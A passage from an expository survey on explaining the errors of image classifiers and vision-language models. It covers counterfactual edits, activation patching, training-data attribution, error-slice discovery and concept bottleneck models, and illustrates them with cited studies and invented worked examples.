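They also argue that the fragments reflect real patterns in the dataset. A new classifier trained only on fragments reached about 95% accuracy on fragments of test pictures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first classifier determined which pixels were kept, and the pattern of kept pixels alone could reveal the label. A second classifier trained on whole pictures classified only 25.8% of the first one's fragments correctly, so whether a fragment is sufficient seems to depend largely on the model.

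If such fragments cause an error, a true explanation of it will be unintelligible. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations can mislead people into thinking that the classifier works as intended. Some tests of heat maps also favour sensible-looking explanations. In the "pointing game", a map scores well if its brightest point falls on the object. Samek and Müller note that this penalises a true map of a classifier that relies on the background. People can still check an unintelligible explanation, for example by masking the rest of the picture and running the classifier again. But they can't use it to predict which other pictures the classifier will get wrong, which is much of the reason they want an explanation.

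A fragment that is enough to produce an answer may not be what produced it. Carter and colleagues used two procedures to find fragments in CIFAR-10 pictures. The procedures found different fragments, and each was enough for a confident answer. Removing only one of them from the whole picture might change nothing, as with the snow and the coat in the husky example.

### Several repairs for one error

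Repairs have a similar problem, since several different changes may each correct the label. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier answers "wolf" whenever

2 × snow − 3 × collar − 1

is above zero, where each feature runs from 0 to 1. A husky in full snow without a collar scores 1, so the classifier calls it a wolf. Removing a little over half the snow corrects the label, and so does adding a little over a third of a collar. If the search changes one feature at a time and treats all features alike, it will choose the collar because that is the smaller change. Both the snow and the missing collar are causes under the definition used so far, but hardly anyone would accept "the dog had no collar" as the reason for the mistake. Most huskies in photographs probably don't wear one. What picks out the snow is that it misled the classifier, and the size of the change doesn't measure that.

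Limits on the search remove some bad answers. Abid and colleagues trained a classifier on dogs that were always either near water or on a bed. Without limits, a search that tested one concept at a time suggested adding water to a picture that already had water. More water would have raised the score for "dog", but a lack of water can't have caused the error. With the limits in place, water dropped down the ranking. The same limits would still allow the collar, because adding a collar to a dog without one is realistic.

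A medical example shows why the choice of repair matters. Abid and colleagues applied their method to a classifier of skin conditions that had missed allergic contact dermatitis in 24 pictures of dark skin. In 23 of them, dark skin was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the label. The pictures themselves were fine. A much more likely cause of the errors is the shortage of dark skin in the training data, which had 259 pictures of the condition on the lightest skin and only 24 on dark skin. The method helped the researchers find this shortage only because they treated the proposed change as a clue and then counted the training pictures. The classifier had got all 23 pictures wrong, so they don't show how often the method would identify dark skin when the classifier was right.

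One way to choose between repairs is to make the opposite change to other pictures. If a checked pattern made the classifier label a coat as a shirt, then adding checks to coats it labels correctly should make it label some of them as shirts. If it doesn't, removing the checks may have corrected the original label for some other reason, such as a change in overall brightness.

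## Tracing the error inside the network

A wrong answer has causes inside the network as well as in the picture. To find the internal causes, researchers change some of the numbers that the network computes and check whether its answer changes. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models. Such a model divides a picture and a question into small pieces and arranges them in a sequence, with one position for each piece. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for each position, called a hidden state. The state at the last position determines the next word of the answer.

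### Information that is present and information that is used

A model's activations can contain the right answer even if that information plays no part in the output. Suppose a probe finds "five legs" in the middle layers of a model that answers "four". The later layers may have computed "four" from other activations, and the probe can't rule this out. Probes can also succeed too easily. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) notes that a probe can count objects in simple synthetic pictures with over 99% accuracy before the model has processed them.

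Changing how a model uses its information gives better evidence. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by trial and error in four simulated environments. Its accuracy on questions about what the pictures showed rose by up to 11 percentage points. Probes on the vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, did about as well after training as before (66–69% in one game). Probes on a middle layer of the language part improved from 81% to as much as 93%, and the model gave slightly more weight to the picture. Adding a fixed boost to that weight in the untrained model produced part of the gain. Some of the original errors therefore came from poor use of information the encoder had supplied.

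A model can also have every fact and combine them badly. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards with prices, weights and other properties, and asked for a selection that obeyed several rules. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when shown each one alone, but only 19.75% of its selections from eight cards were valid. Probes of the models' hidden states could partly identify which cards belonged in the solution, even though the models often chose others.

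### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects the answer. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a case that it gets right and store its activations.
2. Run it on a closely matched case that it gets wrong.
3. Run the wrong case again, but replace the activation at one chosen place with the stored one. The rest of the network then computes as usual.
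4. Compare the new output with the outputs of the first two runs.

A convenient output to compare is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The effect of the copied activation is the share of the gap that it closes:

recovered share = (patched run − wrong run) / (right run − wrong run)

Suppose the right run scores 3.0, the wrong run −1.0 and the patched run 1.0. The recovered share is (1.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0), or one half. The answer also changes, because a score above zero means the network gives the right answer. If the patched run had scored −0.2, the recovered share would have been one fifth but the answer would have stayed wrong, so a researcher who counts only changed answers would miss the effect.

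The two runs have to differ in a controlled way. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked two models whether an object was in a photograph that did contain it, then added noise to the photograph to produce the worse run. They calculated the recovered share from the probability of "yes" instead of a score. Restoring the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, had a strong effect at the last position in the middle layers. The model apparently gathers what it needs from the picture and the question there. But because the noise caused these failures, the tracing shows how a model normally recognises an object. Errors on clear pictures may arise elsewhere.

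Che and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots. They copied hidden states from one picture's run into the other's and checked whether the model then gave the first picture's count. Before layer 15 of 28, copying the states at all the image positions had a large effect. After that, the effect moved to the last position of the prompt, where it peaked at layer 23. The count seems to pass from the image positions to the last position between these layers.

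That handover makes it easy to misjudge where an error began. Once the last position holds the count, copying in its state from a correct run should repair almost any miscount, including one caused by a blurred picture. Dai and colleagues also repaired failed selections by copying states from correct runs, and they warn that the layers where the repair works are not necessarily where the error arose.

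### A null result and a successful suppression

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether such interventions can change a model's errors. Both use POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its hardest version asks about objects that are absent from the picture but often appear alongside the objects in it.

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, passed hidden states from the middle layers of three models straight to the final step to see which answer they favoured. In 68–91% of errors, at least one of these layers favoured the right answer. Zhang then copied whole hidden states from questions the models had answered correctly into the runs that had produced errors. This corrected no errors in two of the models. In the third, copying at any one place corrected at most 1 in 50. Zhang concludes that the right answer is encoded but doesn't affect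 the output.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied object hallucination, defined here as answering "yes" about an absent object. They replaced the picture's activations with noisy ones, restored one component at a time and measured the change in score. Some components had a larger effect on questions the model got right, and others on questions where it hallucinated. When they reduced the second group to a half or a quarter of its normal output, hallucinations fell by 40–76% and accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Reducing the output of randomly chosen components didn't help.

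| | Zhang | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, InternVL3-8B and 14B |
| Errors | Wrong "yes" and wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" only |
| Intervention | Copy the state at one position from a different question | Turn down 6 to 20 components together |
| Result | Almost no answers corrected | 40–76% fewer hallucinations |

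The results don't conflict, even for InternVL3-8B, which appears in both papers, because the interventions are so different. Zhang's could hardly have succeeded, because it paired each error with a question whose right answer was the opposite. Suppose the model said "no" when the right answer was "yes". The right answer to the paired question is then "no", and the model said "no" there too. Zhang copied a state from that second run and counted a success only if the first answer became "yes". Even a state that completely determined the answer would have produced no successes. Zhang chose these pairs so that the copied state could not succeed simply by imposing its own right answer, but this left almost nothing for the test to detect. A better test would erase the encoded "yes" and check whether the final score for "yes" falls.

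The figure of 68–91% is also doubtful. The middle layers favoured "yes" in 95–100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". One would expect this if the middle layers lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. On LLaVA, 74% of the errors were wrong "no" answers, which is close to the 74.5% of errors in which the right answer was supposedly encoded.

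Zhang sorts errors into three kinds. A "prior override" is a wrong answer that matches the model's usual tendency, such as saying "no" too often. A wrong answer that goes against that tendency is "encoded but disconnected" if a middle layer favoured the right answer, and a "perception failure" if none did. Adding the middle-layer scores to the final ones corrected 86% of LLaVA's "encoded but disconnected" errors. It also corrected six of its seven perception failures, where the right answer was supposedly missing, but none of its prior overrides. LLaVA's prior overrides are wrong "yes" answers and its other errors are wrong "no" answers, so a general push towards "yes" would have the same effect. Zhang does not claim that the method improves overall accuracy.

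Liu and colleagues' result is causal, but the intervention did not make any of the five models more accurate. Since hallucinations fell sharply, the models must have missed more of the objects that were present. If half the questions concerned such objects, as in the smaller set used for tuning, Llama went from missing about 12% of them to about 26%, and InternVL3-8B went from about 8% to 22%. The components evidently push the model towards "yes", and turning them down makes it answer "no" more often, whether or not that is correct. The researchers also found fewer hallucinations on a second benchmark, AMBER, but they used only questions whose correct answer was "no", so this test could not show whether the models missed more objects.

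Copying a state at one position can also fail because the states that matter are at other positions. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, gave models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, then copied in states from a picture of the same object in its usual colour. Copying only the last position changed 0–1% of answers to the usual colour, while copying every position changed 60–84%. The image positions accounted for most of the effect and the text positions for almost none. A null result at one position is therefore weak evidence about the layer as a whole.

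Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also argue that a model that calls the blue banana yellow has usually encoded the blue. The hidden states for the blue and yellow bananas differed by about as much when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". Probes could also read the colour about equally well in both cases, which makes it less likely that the model failed to register the colour. The patching shows that the image states influence the answer, but not why the model sometimes answers "yellow". Attempts to steer the models towards the picture improved results by at most 3.8%.

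### When the prompt overrides the picture

Misleading prompts provide the clearest case of a model failing to use what it can extract from a picture. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests three models on pictures whose objects they had already counted correctly. The test prompts overstated the number of objects, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. With up to four objects, the models mostly kept to the true count. With more, they repeated the prompt's number in as many as 80–90% of cases, and even described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

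The researchers traced the error to a few attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. They replaced each head's output with its average, which removes whatever is specific to the input, and ranked the heads by how often the replacement restored the true count. Then they disabled the top three heads in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other two models.

| Model | Repeats the false number | Gives the true number |
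|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43% → 1% | 46% → 78% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% → 3% | 38% → 71% |
| Janus-Pro | 64% → 10% | 31% → 71% |

Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Disabling the targeted heads is a more convincing repair than suppressing hallucinations, because correct answers rose and ordinary counting stayed about as accurate as before. It also made the models less likely to repeat a false colour, so these heads seem to copy more than numbers. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share five of their top ten heads. They have different vision components but the same underlying language model, so the copying probably comes from the language model.

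### Objections and replies

Removing one of two components that carry the same information may change nothing, as with the snow and the coat in the husky example. Later components can also make up for a removed one. Researchers can therefore change several components together, as Liu and colleagues did. When they restored a group of components together, the effect averaged only 32% of the total size of the separate effects, which they take as a sign that the components duplicate one another. But effects in opposite directions would also give a low figure. For example, two independent effects of +3 and −2 have a joint effect of 1, which is 20% of their total size of 5. Many of the measured effects did point in opposite directions, so there may be less duplication than Liu and colleagues infer.

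Patching can also create activations that the network would never produce on its own. Suppose normal activations are pairs of numbers within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are normal, but copying the first number of one into the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from (0, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a setting of this kind, enough copying must produce unnatural activations. The network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a patch can succeed through a pathway that is normally dormant, though researchers dispute how often this happens.

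One check is to measure how unusual the patched activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags activations far from the normal range and marks them as suspect if they also have a large effect. Another check is to compare the patch with random noise. Zhang found one attention head in InternVL3-8B where patching corrected errors in 32% of cases. Random noise of the same size corrected 14%, and setting the head's output to zero corrected 10%. Some of the effect may therefore have come from disturbing the head rather than from the information copied into it.

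The findings may also hold for only one model. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the point where the picture's colour overtakes the usual one varied from 36% to 71% of the way through the network. Liu and colleagues found that different models had a similar broad layout, with the components behind hallucination mostly in early layers and at the ends of the network. But the models had little in common when compared layer by layer, even when they were two sizes of InternVL3. Developers would probably have to repeat the tracing for each new model.

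Patching takes a lot of computing because, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out, it needs an extra run for every layer and position tested. Testing the two main components of each of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers takes 72 extra runs for a single question. Liu and colleagues' full analysis took under 24 hours per model on one graphics processor. A developer studying a recurring error can wait that long, but a system that has to explain an error within seconds probably can't.

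### What a user gets from a trace

A successful trace shows where in the network an error arises and provides a way to test that. For the waterlilies, it might show that disabling ten specific attention heads changes the description from four flowers to three. That would identify a cause of the error, but most users have no way to check it, and "layer 0, head 3" wouldn't tell them why the model was wrong.

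Someone still has to work out what the component does. The researchers could not tell from the heads' attention patterns whether the heads copied from the prompt, so they compared the models' wording before and after disabling the heads. The prompts gave the number as a digit, and Janus-Pro's answers contained a digit 44% of the time with the heads active and 3% with them disabled. This supports an explanation a user could understand, which is that the model copied the number from the question.

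Other components are harder to describe. HeadLens, a tool by Che and colleagues, lists the words that a head's output favours. Zhang used a similar method on the unusual head in InternVL3-8B. Neither "yes" nor "no" was among the head's top five words in any of 50 cases, even though copying its output could change the answer from one to the other. Researchers have also trained models to describe their own activations, but those descriptions need checking too.

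Patching also needs a correct run, which a deployed system may not have. Using probes to choose a repair doesn't require one, but it also doesn't show what caused the error. In the waterlily case, the system could run the plain question "How many waterlilies are there?" and compare that run with the failed one. It would still need some reason to trust the answer to the plain question over the answer to the misleading one.

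## Tracing errors to training data and recurring patterns

Examining only the picture or the network doesn't show why the network came to work that way. The husky classifier, for example, learned from its training photographs to rely on snow, and neither editing a picture nor patching an activation can establish that. Researchers can try to estimate which training examples produced a particular output, or look for what many errors have in common.

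### Which training examples made the difference

Training-data attribution treats training examples as possible causes of an error. To test whether one photograph contributed, researchers would retrain the model without it, keep everything else the same and compare the outputs. Testing every training picture in CIFAR-10 this way would take 50,000 training runs.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the researchers leave the example out. Let f(w) be a quantity measured on the misread picture after training with those weights. For an error, a natural choice is the score for the wrong label minus the score for the right one. The estimate is

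f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ gᵢ · (wᵢ − 1)

where f(1) is the value after ordinary training, with every weight at 1. The number gᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to wᵢ at that point, meaning the rate at which f changes as example i gets slightly more weight. Leaving out a group of examples should therefore change f by minus the sum of their gᵢ.

Suppose a husky is mislabeled because "wolf" beats "husky" by 0.50, and each snowy wolf photograph has a gᵢ of 0.02. Removing one photograph lowers the gap to 0.48, so the label stays the same. Removing 26 lowers it to −0.02 and changes the label to "husky", so the error came from the photographs' combined effect.

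The estimate assumes that the effect of removing an example is proportional to the effect of slightly reducing its weight. Simple models such as linear regression have a formula for the derivatives, but neural networks don't, so researchers have mostly relied on approximations. Another approach, datamodels, does retrain many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression to predict the output based on which examples were included. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes TRAK, a method that needs less computation and approximates the trained model as a linear one.

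In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivatives exactly by working backwards through every training step. They tested the predictions by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model and comparing the actual change in its loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, with the predicted change. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the outcomes in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing. MAGIC scored 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B. Older methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

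Each misread picture needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one picture and a small classifier, a pass took about 15 minutes on one processor, but the total time grows with each error. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of passes by measuring mixtures of several test cases at once. The table shows the rank correlations for 500 test cases.

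| Backward passes | Image classifier, 1% removed | Image classifier, 5% removed | Small language model, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The exact method predicts retraining well, but reducing its computation loses most of that accuracy. Ilyas is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check. The language-model results also cover only fine-tuning, the last stage of training. An error's cause may well lie in the much larger body of data the model learned from earlier. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies of large language models found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers reweight or filter the data.

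Even a score near 1 leaves some doubt about explanations of errors. The tests remove examples at random, but an explanation lists the most influential ones, and removing those together is a larger and less typical change. The linear estimate becomes less accurate as the change grows, as the drop from 0.91 to 0.78 suggests. The tests also measure loss, and a method can rank changes in loss correctly without predicting which removals would change the label. The exact method predicts how one particular model would have turned out with the same starting values and the same order of data, but a model from a new training run might not make the error.

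A more basic difficulty is that attribution ranks only the examples in the training data, but an error may come from examples that are missing. The husky classifier failed because its training data lacked huskies in snow. A list of influential examples would show wolves in snow, and a person would have to notice that there were no huskies in snow.

### Finding groups of inputs that fail together

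Looking at many errors together can make such a gap easier to see. An error slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute and on which a model errs unusually often. The developer usually doesn't know the attribute in advance, so a typical search has four steps:

1. **Embed the inputs.** A second model turns each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have similar lists.
2. **Group them.** A clustering algorithm looks for groups of similar inputs that contain many errors.
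3. **Describe each group in words.** A program or a language model looks for words that fit the failures better than they fit correctly handled inputs of the same class.
4. **Check the description.** The developer compares the error rate on all inputs with the attribute with the rate on all inputs without it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a driving system's detector misses 120 of 1,000 cyclists in a set of test pictures. Clustering finds a group of 110 cyclists, of whom the detector missed 70, and the captions of the missed ones often contain "rain" and "wet". The developer then sorts all 1,000 cyclists by weather:

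| Weather | Cyclists | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Dry | 850 | 30 | 3.5% |

The error rate in rain is 17 times the rate in dry weather, so rain defines an error slice. Comparing the two rates matters because the clustering algorithm chose the group partly for its errors, so a high error rate within the group is expected. Counting only the misses would also be a mistake. Rain appears in 75% of them, but that wouldn't link rain to errors if it also appeared in 75% of all the pictures.

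### Slices in X-rays and street scenes

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of error-prone pictures before identifying which pictures belong to it. It maps an image classifier's activations into a space shared by pictures and sentences, subtracts the average for misclassified pictures from the average for correctly classified ones, and retrieves the captions or medical reports closest to the difference. GPT-4o reads that text, without seeing any pictures, and proposes attributes that the misclassified pictures may lack. LADDER then scores every picture for each attribute and compares error rates.

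They tested the method on six datasets and more than 200 classifiers. One classifier was trained to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. It detected the condition in about 98% of affected patients who had a chest tube and 31% of those who did not. A chest tube is a treatment for collapsed lung, so the classifier had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. It missed most of the untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

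When Ghosh and colleagues retrained the last layer on data balanced for the attributes they had found, accuracy on patients without tubes rose from 60.3% to 76.2%. (The starting figure differs from the earlier 31%, perhaps because the first comparison used LADDER's own scores to determine who had a tube.) This is better evidence of a cause than a difference in error rates, because the researchers changed the training and the errors fell. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the tubes, because balancing the data for tubes also changes the mix of anything else that differs between patients with and without them, such as how far the lung has collapsed.

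A detector can find nine cyclists in a picture and miss the tenth, so *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for error patterns in regions of a picture rather than in whole pictures. A language model proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle at night", some from general knowledge and others from captions of the data. A vision-language model then rates how well each region fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the rating rises. It kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend.

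The check is lenient. It sorts the regions by rating, measures the trend within many short stretches of the list and uses the steepest, and some stretch will often slope upwards by chance. However, a variant that required a statistically significant correlation did about equally well, scoring 0.78 against 0.77 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues had three researchers define 21 kinds of detection error, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching these and 21 kinds of segmentation error to pictures. They measured Precision@10, the share of a method's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the slice. GH-ESD scored 0.73 on detection, and the best earlier method, HiBug2, scored 0.63. A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses relevant to a true slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. Real data would probably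 be harder for both methods, because the team built the benchmark by replacing every prediction outside the defined slices with the right answer, which removed the errors that fit no pattern.

One of the slices, bicycles partly hidden by a person, helped improve a detector. Fine-tuning the detector on all the bicycle pictures in a training set raised its bicycle score from 27.2 to 28.6 out of 100, while giving extra weight to pictures that fit the slice raised it to 33.6.

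Researchers can't be sure which description of a natural error is right. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, therefore planted known faults in chest X-ray classifiers. They grouped the test cases using the images, the written reports, the technical data stored with each image (the metadata), or combinations of these. The table gives Precision@10, except in the last column, which shows the share of all misclassified images that had the attribute, without grouping.

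| Planted fault | Attribute to find | Images only | Best combination | No grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes and other devices appear mainly in pictures without a collapsed lung | Devices | 0.57 | 0.64 (images and metadata) | 0.47 |
| Only 2% of the pictures of enlarged hearts are side views | Side view | 0.62 | 0.91 (metadata only) | 0.30 |
| 30% of the positive labels on frontal views are wrong | Frontal view | 0.67 | 0.74 (reports and metadata) | 0.67 |

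The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because the metadata include which view each picture shows. Wrong labels were the hardest fault to find. For these, grouping by images alone did no better than treating all the errors as one group, and grouping by metadata alone did much worse (0.36).

### Sorting and reproducing errors of reasoning

Language models make too many kinds of error for anyone to list the attributes beforehand. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build the list. For each wrong answer, the model reads the question, any reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists the steps a right answer needs, then finds the first major mistake and gives it a short label. It then merges the labels into broader categories. About 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets produced 17 categories, including "logical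 reasoning error", "incorrect identification" and "specification misinterpretation", which covers misunderstanding the task.

Such a taxonomy can correct assumptions about what a test measures. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors were mistakes that had little to do with reasoning, such as miscounting or leaving out something the question required. A second language model preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen one 92% of the time, but this is an easy test because a random category will often be obviously wrong. The labels also describe how a written answer differs from a correct one, but not necessarily why. A model might make a "counting error" because it misread the objects, lost track of them or copied a number from the question.

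A program that reproduces an error describes it more exactly. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that reproduce errors on ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle, along with someone's wrong answer, and asked it to edit a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

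In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third. This explanation is unusually clear because it shows which feature the solver may have used, why it seemed right and where it fails.

After setting aside apparent slips and copied grids, LeGris and colleagues found matching programs for 49.1% of the human errors (3,636 of 7,402 attempts). For two language models, the share was between 51.5% and 62.8%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. For half the puzzles, they also tried all 16 million possible single-line changes to the reference programs. These changes matched only 25.8% of the human errors on those puzzles, so reproducing many of the errors seems to require several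 changes.

A match proves that the program can produce the wrong answer from that grid, but not that the person or model followed it. Half of the matched human errors had at least two different matching programs, and the search was given the wrong answer as its target. The researchers also planted 148 errors whose true programs they knew. With the largest number of edits they allowed in this check, the search found a matching program for 99.3% of these errors, but the true one only about two-thirds of the time. One way to choose between two candidates would be to give the solver a new grid for which they produce different answers. If the solver again colours the rightmost shape red where the other program would produce something else, the first explanation becomes more credible.

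Conclusions about many errors are safer because the researchers could compare them with a control. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, programs edited to match human errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The editing procedure tends to shorten programs anyway, but programs edited to reproduce correct answers were only 5.2% shorter. People who get these puzzles wrong therefore seem to settle on simpler rules. Models seem to do the same, especially when they reason less. The programs for GPT-OSS-120B's errors were 18.6% shorter than those for correct answers at high effort and 29.3% shorter at low effort. Because the researchers set the effort level, this is some evidence that less reasoning leads to simpler rules.

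The method needs a correct program to edit. ARC puzzles have such programs, but most perception tasks don't, because nobody can write a rule for something like recognising a husky in a few dozen lines of code.

### When a pattern is not the cause

An attribute that errors share may be correlated with their cause without being the cause. In the X-ray experiment with wrong labels, the word that best distinguished the failures was "portable". Liu and colleagues count this as a success, because portable machines take frontal views and the frontal view was the attribute they had planted. But wrong labels in the training data caused the errors. A hospital that took "portable" to be the cause might stop using portable machines without correcting the labels.

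The cyclist example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose many cyclists wear rain capes, which hide the outline of the body. The developer splits the same 1,000 cyclists again:

| | Cyclists | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, cape | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Rain, no cape | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Dry, cape | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Dry, no cape | 830 | 14 | 1.7% |

The detector misses most cyclists in capes whatever the weather and finds most of the others. Rain looked like the cause mainly because people wear capes in the rain. Rain may still have a small effect, although the 10% is based on only five misses. The detector therefore needs more pictures of capes, not simply more pictures of rain. But the developer could split the data this way only after thinking of capes, and another attribute could undermine this explanation too. Adding capes to pictures of cyclists in dry weather, or retraining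 with more capes, would test the explanation directly.

Even a correct pattern may not explain a particular error. The detector missed 85 of the 100 cyclists who wore capes in the rain. At the rate for cyclists without capes, it would have missed about 10. So if the cape is the only relevant difference between the groups, at least 75 of the 85 misses depended on it, but up to 10 might have happened anyway, because of glare on the lens or a parked van. The table can't show whether a particular miss depended on the cape. To find out, the developer has to edit the picture to replace the cape with an ordinary jacket and run the detector again.

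## Models built so that their errors can be read

Developers can avoid some of this detective work by building a model whose intermediate steps already have names. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck, which classifies a picture in two steps. A network scores the picture for features that people have named, such as "yellow bill", and a simpler rule then computes the label from those scores alone:

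ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary networks into bottleneck models, which score a picture's features and then predict its label from those scores. They gave one layer as many units as there were features and trained each unit to match one feature. The training pictures need feature labels, but the finished model predicts the features of new pictures itself.

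### A misread feature or a bad rule

When a bottleneck model gives a wrong label, either g scored a feature incorrectly or f computed the wrong label from correct scores. To find out which, a person corrects any wrong scores and recomputes the label.

Suppose a model separates two species of cuckoo. It adds up the weighted features in the table and subtracts 2.5. If the result is above zero, the model answers "yellow-billed cuckoo". Otherwise, it answers "black-billed cuckoo".

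| | Weight | Bird A, model's score | Bird A, correct | Bird B, model's score | Bird B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bill | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reddish wings | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Large white tail spots | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Result** | | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The model labels Bird A, a black-billed cuckoo, as yellow-billed because it misreads the bill. Correcting the bill alone lowers the result to −2.2 and corrects the label. Correcting the wings and tail but not the bill leaves the result at 0.2 and the label wrong.

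Bird B is a young yellow-billed cuckoo whose bill is still dark. The model labels it black-billed, and correcting every feature doesn't help, so the fault is in the rule. No bird without a yellow bill can score above −0.5, whatever its wings and tail look like. The developer could change the weights or add a feature for the bird's age, but the test doesn't show which would be better.

The explanation for bird A is also incomplete because it doesn't show why the network scored a black bill as yellow. The network that detects the features is as opaque as any other, so finding out why requires the methods used on finished networks, such as editing the picture or patching activations.

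### What the bottleneck cost, and what corrections gained

Koh and colleagues tested bottlenecks with 112 features on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained the two parts in three ways.

| Model | How the label rule was trained | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | On the true features | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | On the network's feature scores | 24.3% |
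| Joint bottleneck | Together with the network | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No features | 17.5% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. It did not lower it on knee X-rays, which the models graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. There, the joint bottleneck's typical error was 0.418 of a grade, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network.

Correcting features helped in both tasks. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten features reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of features, partly because the researchers chose the groups at random. They took the corrections from recorded labels, in effect assuming an expert who never misreads a feature.

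The training method affected how well corrections worked. Without corrections, the independent bottleneck did slightly worse than the others on the X-rays, but it did better than them once all ten features were correct. Its rule was trained on true features, so it could use the corrected ones. In a joint model that gave little weight to matching the features, the scores no longer measured what their names suggested, and corrections slightly increased the error.

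### Features without annotators

Koh and colleagues needed people to label the features, which is expensive. Newer versions use language and vision-language models instead. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which GPT-3 lists features for each class. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, then turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the model can score a feature by how well the picture matches its description. Another version, VLG-CBM, adds detectors to find the named things in the picture.

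Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) drop the fixed list in *Caption Bottleneck Models*. Their model classifies a picture from a free-form caption, and they report accuracy competitive with other methods. A person could easily spot and correct a wrong caption, and a caption can mention something nobody thought to list.

These versions take less work to build and cover more subjects, but nobody has labelled the features by hand, so it is harder to know whether a score for "yellow bill" depends on the bill.

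### Leakage

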